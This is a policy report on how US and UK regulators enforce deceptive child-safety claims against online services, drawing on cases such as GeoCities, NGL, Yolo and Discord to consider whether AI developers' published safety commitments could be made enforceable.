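# What enforcement against deceptive child safety claims teaches about holding AI developers to stated safeguards

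## How governments hold companies to what they say about child safety

In the United States, a company that falsely tells parents its online service protects children can face legal action, even if no law required it to offer that protection. The main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, which has brought such cases against online services since 1998. State attorneys general bring similar cases under their own states' laws. Other laws impose duties regardless of what a company has said, such as getting a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data. Regulators often allege both false statements and breaches of these duties in the same lawsuit, so it is easy to credit one kind of law with the results of the other.

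AI developers now make safety statements too. Some publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Most of these safeguards are promises rather than legal duties, which raises the question of whether the law against false statements can make them binding. The enforcement record on child safety is a good place to look for an answer, because regulators have had more than two decades to try the method there. Claims-based enforcement is legal action over a false or misleading statement, while a duty-based rule is a legal requirement that applies even to a company that has promised nothing.

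### What makes a statement deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act declares "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful. The FTC still relies on the definition of "deceptive" in its Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), a letter to a congressional committee. The definition has three elements, which a hypothetical messaging app for ten-year-olds can illustrate. The app's developer tells parents on the download page, "Our filter blocks bullying," but the app has no filter.

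The company must first have said, omitted or done something that is likely to mislead. This is simple to show here because the claim is express. Its meaning is clear from the words themselves, so the FTC's lawyers need only show that the filter does not exist. They do not have to find a parent who believed the claim. If the page showed only a cartoon shield swallowing a nasty message, the FTC would have to work out the implied claim from the page as a whole, and might need outside evidence of how parents understood it. An omission can also mislead, for instance if the filter exists but checks only messages in English and the company does not disclose this. But the FTC noted that not all omissions are deceptive, even where the missing information would have helped consumers.

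The second element is how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim or, when a company aims at a particular group, how a reasonable member of that group would. The FTC would therefore judge the download page from a parent's point of view and a pop-up message inside the app from that of a ten-year-old, who is likely to believe more. A correction in small print may not be enough to fix a false headline. A company is not responsible for every odd reading of its words (the stock example is the person who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark). The FTC also generally allows puffery, which is praise too vague or inflated for anyone to rely on. "The friendliest app on earth" would probably count as puffery, but "Our filter blocks bullying" would not.

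Finally, the claim must be material, which means likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety, so the app's owner would have a hard time arguing that parents did not care about the filter. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive, so the statement would still be deceptive if the company's managers sincerely believed that their engineers had switched the filter on.

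### Unfairness, state law and COPPA

Suppose instead that the app had never mentioned bullying. The FTC would have little basis for a deception claim and would have to rely on section 5's ban on unfair practices. An unfair practice is one that does consumers substantial injury, or probably will, when they have no reasonable way to avoid it and the benefits to them or to competition do not make up for it. The FTC set out these tests in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress later wrote them into the Act. Under the letter, unwarranted health and safety risks can count as injury, but emotional harm ordinarily does not, which would make a case over bullying harder to bring. A footnote leaves room for extreme cases with tangible injury. The FTC would also have to weigh the app's benefits to children against the harm they suffer on it, which it does not have to do when a company has said something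 untrue. The FTC does bring unfairness claims over children's services, as in its 2024 action against the anonymous messaging app NGL, but it has to show more than it would in a deception case.

State attorneys general usually enforce their states' own statutes against unfair and deceptive practices. Many of these statutes resemble section 5, and some are based directly on it. Sawchak (2012) traces North Carolina's statute to the federal one and notes that early decisions told state courts to take guidance from federal law. He also complains that the courts gradually stopped following that guidance on unfairness and relied instead on a list of adjectives whose application they could rarely explain, which made outcomes hard to predict. Courts in different states may therefore judge the same conduct differently, perhaps more so for unfairness than for a plain false statement.

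The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, is a duty-based law that covers services directed to children under 13 and other services that actually know they are collecting a young child's data. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires such a service to post a notice of what it collects and how it uses the data, and to get verifiable consent from a parent. The service must let parents see the data and stop its further use. It may not make a game or prize conditional on a child giving more data than the activity needs, and it must keep reasonable security. A service can also comply by following FTC-approved industry guidelines, an arrangement known as a safe harbor. All of these duties concern personal data, so COPPA would not apply to the missing bullying filter.

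The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general share enforcement of COPPA. The FTC wrote the detailed rule, which took effect in April 2000, and investigates breaches. To seek a civil penalty, which is a fine paid to the government, the FTC must first notify the Attorney General. Under the U.S. Code, it may generally bring the suit itself only if the Justice Department has not acted within 45 days. State attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of their residents, after notifying the FTC where feasible. They cannot bring a COPPA case against a defendant while a federal case against that defendant over the same rule is pending.

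The FTC has recently become less independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. The ruling ended a protection that commissioners had held for 91 years. A president who dislikes a line of cases can now stop it more easily at the federal level, so state attorneys general matter more.

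### The path of a case

Cases often begin with someone outside the government. Toysmart, an online toy shop, promised in its privacy policy that customers' information would "never be shared with a third party." In May 2000 it announced that it was closing and selling its assets. TRUSTe, a non-profit that had licensed Toysmart to display its privacy seal, then told the FTC about a possible breach of that policy, and FTC staff found the customer list up for sale. The agency sued on July 10 and announced a settlement later that month.

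Few cases move that fast. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), its investigations are normally secret. The Commission can issue civil investigative demands, which compel a company to produce documents, give testimony or answer questions in writing. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. Most of the companies in this history settled at about this point. A company that settles an administrative case signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The FTC publishes the terms for comment, usually for thirty days, before deciding whether to make them final.

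A company that contests an FTC complaint goes to trial before an administrative law judge at the agency. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the full Commission, and the company can then appeal to a federal court. The FTC can also skip its own process and ask a federal court for an injunction, as it did with Toysmart.

These cases usually end in an order. A company can face civil penalties the first time it breaks the COPPA Rule, but generally not for a first false statement under section 5. Once it is under a final order, it owes a penalty for each violation of that order.

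### Three kinds of case

Government cases involving children rest on false statements alone, breached duties alone, or both. This report sorts them by what the government alleged the company did rather than by legal label, because COPPA treats any violation of its rule as an unfair or deceptive practice, even if no one said anything false.

The GeoCities case was about false statements. GeoCities hosted personal web pages in themed "neighborhoods", including a children's area called the Enchanted Forest. In August 1998, before COPPA existed, it settled what the FTC called its first case involving internet privacy. The FTC's *GeoCities; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (1998) lists three alleged misrepresentations. GeoCities said it used members' registration details only to send them the offers they had asked for, but it had sold or rented the details to others. It said it would not pass on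 "optional" answers without permission, but it did. It also gave the impression that it collected and kept the information children entered to join its GeoKidz Club, but outside volunteers ran the club and held the data.

The order required GeoCities to do more than tell the truth. The company had to obtain parents' consent before collecting data from children aged twelve and under, and the order was to last twenty years. A case about statements had thus created a duty, two months before Congress passed a similar one for everybody. The order bound only GeoCities, and when the Commission made it final, Commissioner Orson Swindle wrote that his vote did not necessarily mean he would support "imposing these requirements on other commercial Internet sites".

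In 2001, at the FTC's request, the Justice Department sued Girls' Life, a magazine website for girls aged 9 to 14. Every count in the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunctive, and Other Relief* (2001) alleges a breach of duties under the COPPA Rule, and the complaint does not accuse the site of making any false statements. The site took children's names and addresses for contests, sometimes printed their full names and ages beside their poems, and did not ask parents for consent. It posted no privacy policy until about October 2000, so before then it had made hardly any privacy claims that could have been false. Girls' Life paid $30,000.

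The FTC charged Toysmart with falsely promising never to share customer data. It then added its first charge under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), alleging that the site had collected names, e-mail addresses and ages from children under 13 without telling parents or getting their consent.

Most of the recent cases on the FTC's own list are easy to classify. Disney's $10 million settlement, which a judge approved in December 2025, was about duties, because it concerned data collected without parental notice or consent from children watching videos on YouTube. Cognosphere, a video game company, agreed to pay $20 million over both a children's privacy breach and deception about what in-game purchases really cost and the odds of winning rare prizes. A case can therefore fall into the mixed class without any false statement about keeping children safe, and it would be a mistake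 to count the whole $20 million as a penalty for breaking a safety promise.

### Whether the method could reach AI promises

The main argument for using this law on AI developers is that it already exists and does not require anyone to agree first on what safe means. Wiggin and Dana's *Beware* (2000), a law firm's note to clients, warned that companies with websites could face liability even though no specific internet privacy legislation applied to them. When the FTC charged GeoCities, it compared the company's statements with its conduct, without having to decide how much data a children's club ought to collect. That is a large advantage with AI, since experts disagree about what adequate testing of a model would involve.

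By comparison, lawmakers are slow to create new duties, even to protect children, a goal with broad political support. The Senate passed an update of COPPA in March 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act ("COPPA 2.0") Unofficial redline comparison*, 2026), and the House put its own version into a larger package. The House passed that package 267–117 in June, but without the duty of care that senators call essential (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). A Senate committee unanimously approved a rival bill in August, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

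The main argument against this approach is that a company can avoid liability by promising less. The owner of the bullying app could delete one sentence from the download page, or change it to "we care about kindness", and there would be no deception case even if the bullying continued. An AI developer could do the same to its safety documents. Worse, developers would face more liability the more detail they published, and little if they published nothing.

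There are two replies to this problem, though neither fully resolves it. First, companies make safety claims because customers want to hear them, so staying silent can lose them business. Second, a company cannot always take back a promise people have already acted on. The Toysmart settlement allowed the company to sell its customer list only to a buyer in a related market that took over the whole website, and the buyer needed customers' consent to use the old data in new ways. The FTC approved the settlement 3–2, with Commissioner Swindle dissenting against any sale because "'never' really means never." The settlement therefore enforced a weaker version of Toysmart's original promise. It is not obvious what the equivalent would be for an AI developer that rewrites its promises before releasing the next model.

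The early record on children gives the objection some support. When the FTC (2001) announced the Girls' Life settlement, it cited a study in which 24 percent of children's websites had posted a privacy policy in 1998, compared with 91 percent a year after the COPPA Rule took effect. The 1998 figure suggests that most sites did not bother to post a policy when they had no duty to. It is not evidence that companies kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, since the FTC had barely begun to bring any, and a before-and-after comparison cannot establish how much of the rise COPPA caused. Still, a duty to publish creates more statements to which the law against deception can apply. BigMailbox, an e-mail provider that settled alongside Girls' Life, had to post a privacy policy under the rule. Its policy falsely claimed that children under 13 could not open an account without a parent's consent. The settlement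 barred the company from making deceptive claims in the policy as well as from breaking the rule again.

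## Which safety statements can be enforced

BigMailbox's false claim was easy to check because the company either asked for a parent's consent or did not. Most of what companies say about child safety is less specific. They call an app a safe space, say they don't tolerate bullies, or mention technology that keeps harm out. Whether anyone can enforce such a claim depends mainly on how much it commits the company to. It also depends on two defenses, one from a 1996 statute and one from the Constitution, that companies raise when the harm comes from what their users write.

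### How wording becomes a claim

The FTC's elements of deception cover implied claims as well as express ones, and the anonymous messaging app NGL made both. NGL said outright on its website that artificial intelligence filtered out bullying. It also put a button marked "who sent this" beneath each message, and tapping the button opened an offer for a paid subscription. A teenager would naturally conclude that subscribers learned the sender's name, but subscribers got only hints, such as the time of the message and the type of phone.

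The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) also contains an example of a half-truth. NGL had been sending users automated messages that looked as if friends had written them. In August 2022, after complaints, it added a line saying they came from "team NGL". That was true, but Joao Figueiredo, one of the two founders, told colleagues that people would read the line and still not think "this is an automated message". A true statement that leaves a false impression in place can be deceptive. Complete silence is harder to challenge, so a regulator will usually look for a statement the company made and argue that it left out the important part.

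Under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, a company can also break the law by making an objective claim about a product without already having a reasonable basis for it. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard Monthly Update May 2026* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes a recent case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that it said would help children and teenagers grow taller. The FTC alleged that TruHeight lacked scientific evidence for this claim and that its own employees and vendors had written some of the reviews. The proposed settlement imposes a $4 million judgment. For the allegation about missing evidence, the FTC did not have to prove that the supplements failed to work.

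The doctrine could be very useful against AI developers, because outsiders often cannot run the test that would settle whether a safety claim is true. In guidance to businesses about NGL, the FTC wrote that AI-related claims "aren't puffery" and need solid proof. That is too broad as a general rule, since a company could surely call its AI magical without needing proof. The FTC did not rely on the doctrine when it sued NGL. It alleged that the company's claims were false because the filter failed, not that the company had never tested it.

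### Five statements, from vague to testable

Three adults and a foundation sued TikTok and YouTube after reporting videos of choking challenges and other dangerous content, most of which the companies left up. In *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California sorted seven of the companies' safety statements by whether they could be false at all. Two of them appear below, with three statements from anonymous messaging apps. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they relied on a statement and were harmed as a result, while the FTC does not, so a claim about the same statement can fail in a private suit and succeed in an FTC case.

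1. **"Safe space for teens" (NGL).** On its own this is probably puffery. The FTC quoted the phrase in its complaint but left it out of the three misrepresentations it actually charged. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Grindr Inc*, decided in February 2025, a federal appeals court found a similar line about a "safe and secure environment" too general to enforce.

2. **"We don't allow" dangerous games, dares or challenges (TikTok).** This describes a rule. The judge held that having a rule against such videos is not the same as saying there are none on the platform. A case might still be possible if a company had no such rule, or had one and never applied it.

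3. **"If you send harassing messages to our users, your identity will be revealed" (Yolo).** The consequence is definite but the trigger is not, because people disagree about what counts as harassing. Private plaintiffs lost a case over this sentence and others like it in May 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Anonymous Messaging App Escapes Deceptive Ad Suit Over Bullying* (2026) reported. A regulator could do better with proof that Yolo had never unmasked anyone, since at zero the exact definition hardly matters.

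4. **AI moderation that will "filter out harmful language and bullying" (NGL).** "World class", the boast that came with it, is puffery, but the rest names a tool and a result. A tester can send the app an insult and see whether it arrives. The difficulty is how much failure makes the claim false. A filter that missed most insults would be an easy case, and one that missed a tenth of them would not.

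5. **"Every report that is sent to TikTok is checked" (TikTok).** The company's own records should settle this one. The judge called it and two similar statements "a closer call" but held that they could be true or false. The plaintiffs lost on this point only because none of them had alleged relying on any of the three. A regulator would not have had that problem.

The last statement is the easiest to test, but it commits TikTok to very little. An automated scan lasting a fraction of a second might count as checking, and TikTok could check every report and remove nothing. Statements about what a company does are generally easier to prove false than statements about how safe people will be, but parents mostly care about safety. Similarly, an AI developer that says it tests every model before release has made a checkable statement, but a poor test might be enough to make it true.

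Bloomberg Law's *Take Another Look at Your Terms of Use and Section 230 Immunity* warns online services that they risk lawsuits when their terms go beyond aspirational goals and make enforceable promises.

### The NGL case

NGL, short for "not gonna lie", let people collect anonymous messages from their social media followers. Fewer than 1,000 people downloaded it in the six months after its launch in December 2021. According to the FTC, Figueiredo and his co-founder Raj Vir then began sending users fake messages such as "I know what you did" and "are you straight?" Downloads reached the millions that summer. The company targeted schoolchildren in particular. It set up Instagram pages for individual high schools, and Figueiredo suggested looking for popular girls on cheerleading squads' pages.

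NGL's website had a "Safety Center" for worried adults. The company told the public that its "world class AI content moderation" used "deep learning and rule-based character pattern-matching algorithms" and could interpret emojis in context.

The FTC set out what the company knew. The founders had shared articles about the harm done by earlier anonymous apps, including Yolo, which Snapchat had suspended in 2021 amid allegations of widespread bullying. Vir nevertheless asked Yolo's chief executive for design information. When journalists tested NGL's filter, it let through "You're fat," "Everyone hates you" and threatening messages with a knife emoji. People at NGL read several of the journalists' articles. In June 2022 a user wrote that a friend had attempted suicide because of the app, and in early 2023 an assistant principal in New York complained that students were using it to send threats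 and sexually explicit content. Despite the articles and complaints, NGL did not change its claims about the filter.

The FTC did not need to prove that NGL knew any of this to show deception, though the company's knowledge makes an innocent mistake hard to believe. The most damning internal messages concern other parts of the business. In one, the product lead wrote "Lol suckers" in response to a customer who had paid to learn a sender's name and had not been told it. The complaint quotes nobody at NGL admitting that the filter did not work. To show that it didn't, the FTC relied on evidence from outside the company: the press tests and complaints from users, parents and schools.

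The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney announced a settlement on the day they sued, July 9, 2024. The defendants agreed to pay $5 million, of which $4.5 million was for consumers and $500,000 was a civil penalty for the District Attorney's office. Besides the false claim about the AI filter, the lawsuit covered the fake messages, the subscription charges, breaches of COPPA and unfair marketing to minors, and the FTC did not say how much of the money related to the filter. Refunds to subscribers probably account for much of the total.

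The order also bans the defendants from offering any anonymous messaging app to people under 18. Perkins Coie's *FTC Order Bans Anonymous Messaging App from Serving Minors* (2024) notes that the FTC had never before required a business to block minors from an online service. ZwillGen's *We're "Not Gonna Lie," FTC's Settlement Contains Novel Requirement for Neutral Age-Gate* (2024) points out that the FTC's earlier settlement with the game company Epic Games required protections for teenagers but did not ban them. NGL must ask users for their month and year of birth without hinting at the right answer, and must turn away anyone who gives an age under 18, but a fifteen-year-old who lies can still get in.

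In its provision most relevant to AI, the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2024) permanently bars the company and both founders from misrepresenting "the capabilities of any artificial intelligence or machine learning technology". The ban covers any product or service, so it will still apply to Vir and Figueiredo in future ventures. It does not require them to build a filter that works, or to have one at all. Lying about AI was already illegal, but under the order either man would also be in contempt of court if he did it. Neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

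The founders were personally liable because of their own actions. Vir wrote much of the app's code, Figueiredo handled marketing and customer support, and both discussed the complaints in text messages. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported suing them but said she was uncomfortable with holding executives liable merely for overseeing a legitimate business. The distinction between participating and overseeing hardly matters at a two-founder startup. At a large AI developer, however, one team may run the safety tests, another may write the public summary, and a chief executive may approve it without reading the results. Under Holyoak's view, that executive would probably not be personally liable.

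All five commissioners voted for the case, but the two Republicans, Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, had reservations about one part of it. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2024) called the unfair marketing charge a "novel theory". He agreed that NGL had marketed its app unfairly, given the fake messages, but not that marketing an anonymous app to teenagers is always illegal, since anonymity can help a teenager ask for help and the Constitution protects anonymous speech. The libertarian magazine Reason (2024) called the FTC's actions "disturbing overreach".

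Ferguson fully supported the deception charge over the fake messages. He did not discuss the AI filter, but Holyoak counted the gap between the company's claim about it and the bullying as one of the company's wrongs. Although the commissioners disagreed about what a company may offer children, they agreed that it may not lie to them. Because Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, that agreement is more useful to anyone hoping for similar cases about AI.

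### Section 230 and broken promises

NGL settled, so no court decided whether it could have used Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, the defense internet companies usually raise first. Under Section 230, an online service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posts. Congress passed it after a New York court held a message board responsible for its users' posts because it had deleted some offensive ones and missed others. That ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 lets them moderate, even badly, without becoming liable for the messages they miss.

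Kristin Bride's lawsuit against Yolo tested whether platforms can also make false statements about their moderation. Her son Carson died by suicide in 2020 after receiving a stream of abusive messages through the app. Yolo had told new users that it would ban people for inappropriate use and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. It had about ten million users and no more than ten staff. The plaintiffs, who included three other young users, alleged that Yolo had never carried out either threat. When Bride wrote to Yolo's address for law enforcement, her message bounced. She and the advocacy group Fairplay later filed a complaint about NGL that preceded the FTC's action, according to Fairplay (2024).

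A lower court dismissed all of *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc* under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived part of it in August 2024. Judge Siler (2024) asked where the duty that Yolo had allegedly broken came from and what it required the company to do. Section 230 applies if the duty comes from being a publisher, or if the company can meet it only by policing users' posts. A promise is a separate source of duty, as the court had said in 2009. In that case, a Yahoo employee promised a woman to get fake profiles that showed her naked taken down, but nothing happened. The woman could not sue Yahoo for carelessly leaving the profiles up, but she could sue over the broken promise.

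Therefore, only the claims that Yolo had misrepresented its policy survived. Section 230 blocked the claims that an anonymous app for teenagers is dangerously designed and that Yolo should have warned users of the danger, because those claims relied on general duties of care rather than on the company's own statements.

Six months later, a case in the same court showed that this helps little if the words are vague. A 15-year-old boy had joined the dating app Grindr by stating that he was over 18, and alleged that four men he met through it raped him. He claimed, among other things, that Grindr had misrepresented its app as "designed to create a safe and secure environment for its users". The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred this claim too, because the statement described a moderation policy and made no specific promise. The court also thought the statement was too general to enforce.

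The plaintiffs suing Yolo got past Section 230 but still lost, even though the company had gone out of business and stopped defending itself. *The YOLO Remand* (Goldman, 2026) quotes at length from the two rulings. The judge contrasted Yolo's statements with "this moisturizer is oil-free", which is either true or false. Yolo's statements depended on whether somebody was harassing, inappropriate or unkind, and he found those conditions too subjective. He also read the statements as threats to bullies, not promises to their victims, and thought the plaintiffs could not reasonably have relied on those threats.

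Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, concludes that the appeal gave grieving families false hope. He may be right about private lawsuits, but a state attorney general would have an easier time, at least under a statute that does not require proof of reliance. The case would then depend on how a reasonable user understood the statement, and a threat to unmask bullies also reassures everyone else. The subjective wording would still be a problem for any plaintiff.

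Section 230 will probably matter less to AI developers, because it protects a service from liability for other people's content. A company will find it harder to argue that text its own model generated came from someone else. This is one way the suits over ChatGPT differ from those over social media.

### The First Amendment

Yolo also argued that the First Amendment let it choose its own moderation policy, so no court could penalize it for how it moderated. The trial judge rejected this in February 2025, reasoning that a company's interest in controlling its platform is separate from whether it can and will do what it has said. Ferguson made a similar point in the NGL case when he wrote that the Constitution does not protect fraud.

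Goldman, in *First Amendment Doesn't Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices*, objects that the Constitution protects commercial speech and even some false speech. He also cites *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which a court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass, to a legal requirement that services enforce their stated policies. He sees no real difference between suing a company over its moderation and suing it over its description of that moderation. The two differ in practice, though, because a company that loses a deception case can keep moderating as before, provided it describes what it does accurately.

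Goldman's argument is stronger when a court would have to redo the moderation to tell whether the description was false. The trial judge came to share this concern in March 2026. He wrote that if Yolo had looked at some of the messages and decided that they did not break its rules, a court that disagreed would be overruling an editorial judgment. A court can test a claim that staff check every report by counting the reports, without deciding what bullying is. Precise wording therefore weakens both the constitutional defense and the argument that a statement is puffery.

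### Discord's message-safety feature

In April 2025 New Jersey's attorney general sued Discord, a chat service, under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2025) alleges that Discord misled parents and children about its safety settings for direct messages, and knew that its safety features could not protect its young users. Digital Policy Alert's *Attorney General lawsuit was filed against Discord over alleged safety misrepresentations* reports that the state is challenging claims about one named feature, "Safe Direct Messaging". The state also challenges the phrase "safe space for teens", which the FTC left out of its charges against NGL.

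The claim about the feature looks much stronger than the one about the slogan. Calling a setting "safe" tells parents something about what it does, which the state can compare with how the software worked. Particle.news' *New Jersey Files Landmark Lawsuit Against Discord Over Child Safety Failures*, a news summary, says that the default setting left messages from "friends" unscanned. If so, the state can argue that the label was a half-truth, because the feature scanned some messages but not those from a stranger whose friend request a child had accepted. Discord could reply that it explained the setting to anyone who looked. The argument would then be about whether parents were likely to see the explanation, and nobody would have to define harassment.

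Other parts of the suit are more vulnerable because they resemble the design claims that failed against Yolo. In them, New Jersey complains of lax oversight and of default settings that let strangers contact children. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind New Jersey's courts, but none of those courts had decided the point a year after the state sued. The two sides spent part of that year disputing whether the case belonged in federal or state court. In April 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court, citing New Jersey's sovereign interest in enforcing its own laws, according to MLex's *US judge remands New Jersey lawsuit against Discord back to state court* (2026).

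Some other states' cases are further along. In May 2026, a Vermont Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *State of Vermont v. TikTok Inc*, which combines claims of unfair design and deception. New Mexico's case against Meta has reached a verdict.

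## How false child safety claims are discovered

Before suing Meta, New Mexico had investigators pose as children on Facebook and Instagram. More often, regulators have relied on someone else to find the problem, such as a parent who complains, a hacker who breaks in, a journalist who tests a filter, or an employee who leaves with documents. Each sees a different part of the company, and a false claim can last for years if it concerns a part that none of them sees.

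### Complaints, hacks and press tests

Parents and teachers can see harm but can rarely tell what caused it. The assistant principal who complained to NGL about threats against students could not tell whether the AI filter had missed the threats, was switched off or had never existed. Complaints are therefore mostly useful as leads. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, encourages users to report harmful content and problems with safety features, partly to help it decide whether to act. Parents find it even harder to notice a false claim about data, because a phone gives no sign that a racing game is sending a child's location to an advertiser.

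A security breach can accidentally expose a false claim about how a company protects children's data. VTech, which makes electronic toys, said in its privacy policy that it would encrypt most of the personal information families submitted. About 2.25 million parents had registered accounts for nearly 3 million children. In November 2015 a journalist told the company that a hacker had got into its network, and in 2018 the FTC alleged that VTech had encrypted none of the information. VTech paid $650,000 to settle that charge along with others under COPPA. A breach shows how a company stored its data only after someone has taken it, and it doesn't show whether moderators read abuse reports.

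Journalists can discover false claims by testing products themselves. Reporters tested NGL's filter with only a phone and a few insults, and the FTC later used their results. They could not work out how often the filter failed, which would have mattered if NGL had promised to catch most bullying. Small tests of AI safeguards have the same weakness. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts got no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. That result is enough to disprove a promise that parents will always get a warning, but not a promise that they usually will.

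### A test of 5,855 children's apps

Researchers who automate their tests can get much closer to measuring a failure rate. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, ran 5,855 popular free Android apps and recorded what data they sent and to whom. All the apps belonged to Designed for Families, a Google program that required developers to agree that their apps complied with COPPA.

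The researchers modified Android to log each time an app opened protected data, such as the phone's location or contacts. They also passed the phone's internet traffic through a tool that could decrypt most of it. Then a program called the Monkey, which Google supplies to developers, tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes. With eight phones, the team could test about 1,000 apps a day. Random tapping suited the legal question because it cannot amount to a parent's consent, and a child could trigger any data collection that the Monkey triggered.

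The team compared the Monkey with a human tester on 401 apps. The Monkey missed 39 percent of the screens the person found, while the person missed 9 percent of the screens the Monkey found. An app that behaved well for ten minutes might have behaved badly on a screen the Monkey never reached, so the researchers treated their results as a minimum.

They concluded that roughly 57 percent of the apps potentially violated COPPA. That figure combines problems of very different seriousness. Forty percent of the apps had sent identifiers or other sensitive information at least once without standard encryption. About 19 percent sent identifiers to advertising or analytics firms whose own terms banned their use in children's apps. Only 4.8 percent shared location or contact details without consent. One developer, Tiny Lab, made 81 of the apps that sent GPS coordinates to advertisers, including *Fun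 Kid Racing*, which people had installed at least ten million times. New Mexico's attorney general sued Tiny Lab, Google and several advertising firms that September.

The researchers could see data leave the phone, but not what happened to it afterwards. COPPA allows an app to send an identifier without consent to show an ad that suits the app, but not one based on the child's past behavior. To know which kind of ad the identifier was used for, the researchers would have needed to know how the advertising firm handled it internally. Sometimes there was a strong hint in the traffic. For example, developers could mark a request as coming from a children's app, but of the 1,280 apps that used Facebook's software, 836 never sent the marker and 342 set it to "false".

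The team mostly measured possible COPPA violations, not false statements. But every developer in the sample had told Google that it complied with COPPA, so a violation would also make that assurance false. Google faced some legal risk too, because the FTC had warned app stores not to "misrepresent the level of oversight they provide" for children's apps, and Reyes and colleagues found little sign that Google was enforcing its own program's rules.

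These results describe Android apps from almost a decade ago, but a later study suggests that the problem persisted. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2023) found trackers in 81 percent of the apps in Google's family category. Because the study counted trackers rather than potential COPPA violations, this figure cannot show whether compliance had improved since 2018.

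### Why certification missed the same problems

Under COPPA's safe harbor, industry groups review the companies that join them and usually deal with any problem before the FTC does. Each group's guidelines must protect children at least as well as the law does. Seven organizations ran approved programs in March 2018.

Reyes and colleagues examined whether certified apps protected privacy better. Only two of the seven certifying organizations published lists of the apps or developers they had certified, so the researchers searched for seals and for mentions in privacy policies. They found 237 certified apps. Of these, 24 (10.1 percent) sent location or contact details without consent, about double the rate in the full sample. A third of the certified apps sent identifiers to firms whose terms ruled out children's apps, compared with 19 percent of the full sample. TRUSTe, which had alerted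 the FTC to Toysmart, had certified 24 of the 237 apps, and ten of those sent location or contact details.

Parents had no good reason to think a certified app was safer than any other. But the findings do not show that certification made apps worse, because the sample was small, some of the sharing may have fallen under COPPA's exemptions, and companies that collect a lot of data may be more eager to get a seal.

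The certification schemes could miss a breach for several reasons. Some seals covered a company's website but not its apps. An app's behavior also depends on advertising code written by other firms, and some of that code determines who receives the data while the app is running. A developer could therefore answer a certifier's questions honestly but incorrectly, and Reyes and colleagues suspected that many violations were accidents of this kind. To catch them, a certifier would have had to run the app and watch its traffic, as Reyes and colleagues did. Certifiers also earn fees from the companies they review, so a strict certifier risks losing customers to a lenient one.

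TRUSTe told the public that it recertified companies every year, but the FTC alleged in 2014 that it had skipped this more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. In 2021 another organization, Aristotle, left the list of approved schemes after FTC staff raised concerns that it was not monitoring its members properly. Amendments to the COPPA Rule that took effect in June 2025 require the schemes to publish their membership lists, which Reyes and colleagues had to search for.

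### What insiders can show

Outside tests rarely show what managers knew. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave journalists and officials many internal documents, including the company's research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. No outsider could have reproduced that research, because only the company had the records and access to its users. Dozens of states sued Meta two years later.

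An insider can only reveal what somebody at the company wrote down or said. If NGL never measured its filter's failure rate, no employee could have leaked the number. Relying on leaks therefore wrongly favors companies that don't test their safeguards over companies that test them and ignore the results. Leaks are also unpredictable, since they depend on an employee who is willing to risk a career. When the FTC began asking about chatbots in 2025, one of its commissioners cited reports that the companies' own employees had warned them, according to The Washington Times (2025). A regulator that can demand answers does not have to wait for an employee to come forward.

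### False answers to regulators

Companies do not always answer such demands accurately. Ofcom wanted to tell parents how many families used Family Pairing, TikTok's parental control. Stephenson Harwood's *Ofcom fines TikTok for failure to comply with information request* (2024), a law firm's note, reports that Ofcom sent a formal notice on July 6, 2023, and TikTok answered on September 4. On December 1, while the two sides were discussing publication, TikTok disclosed that a technical problem had made its figures wrong. Research Live's *Ofcom fines TikTok £1.875m over information sharing breach* explains that Ofcom had to cut its findings on the effectiveness of TikTok's parental controls from a report on children's safety. Ofcom did not get accurate data until the following March, and even then it was partial.

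Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million in July 2024. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with a statutory information request* (2023, later updated with the outcome), the fine included a 25 percent discount because TikTok admitted liability and settled, and it would have been "significantly higher" if TikTok had not reported itself.

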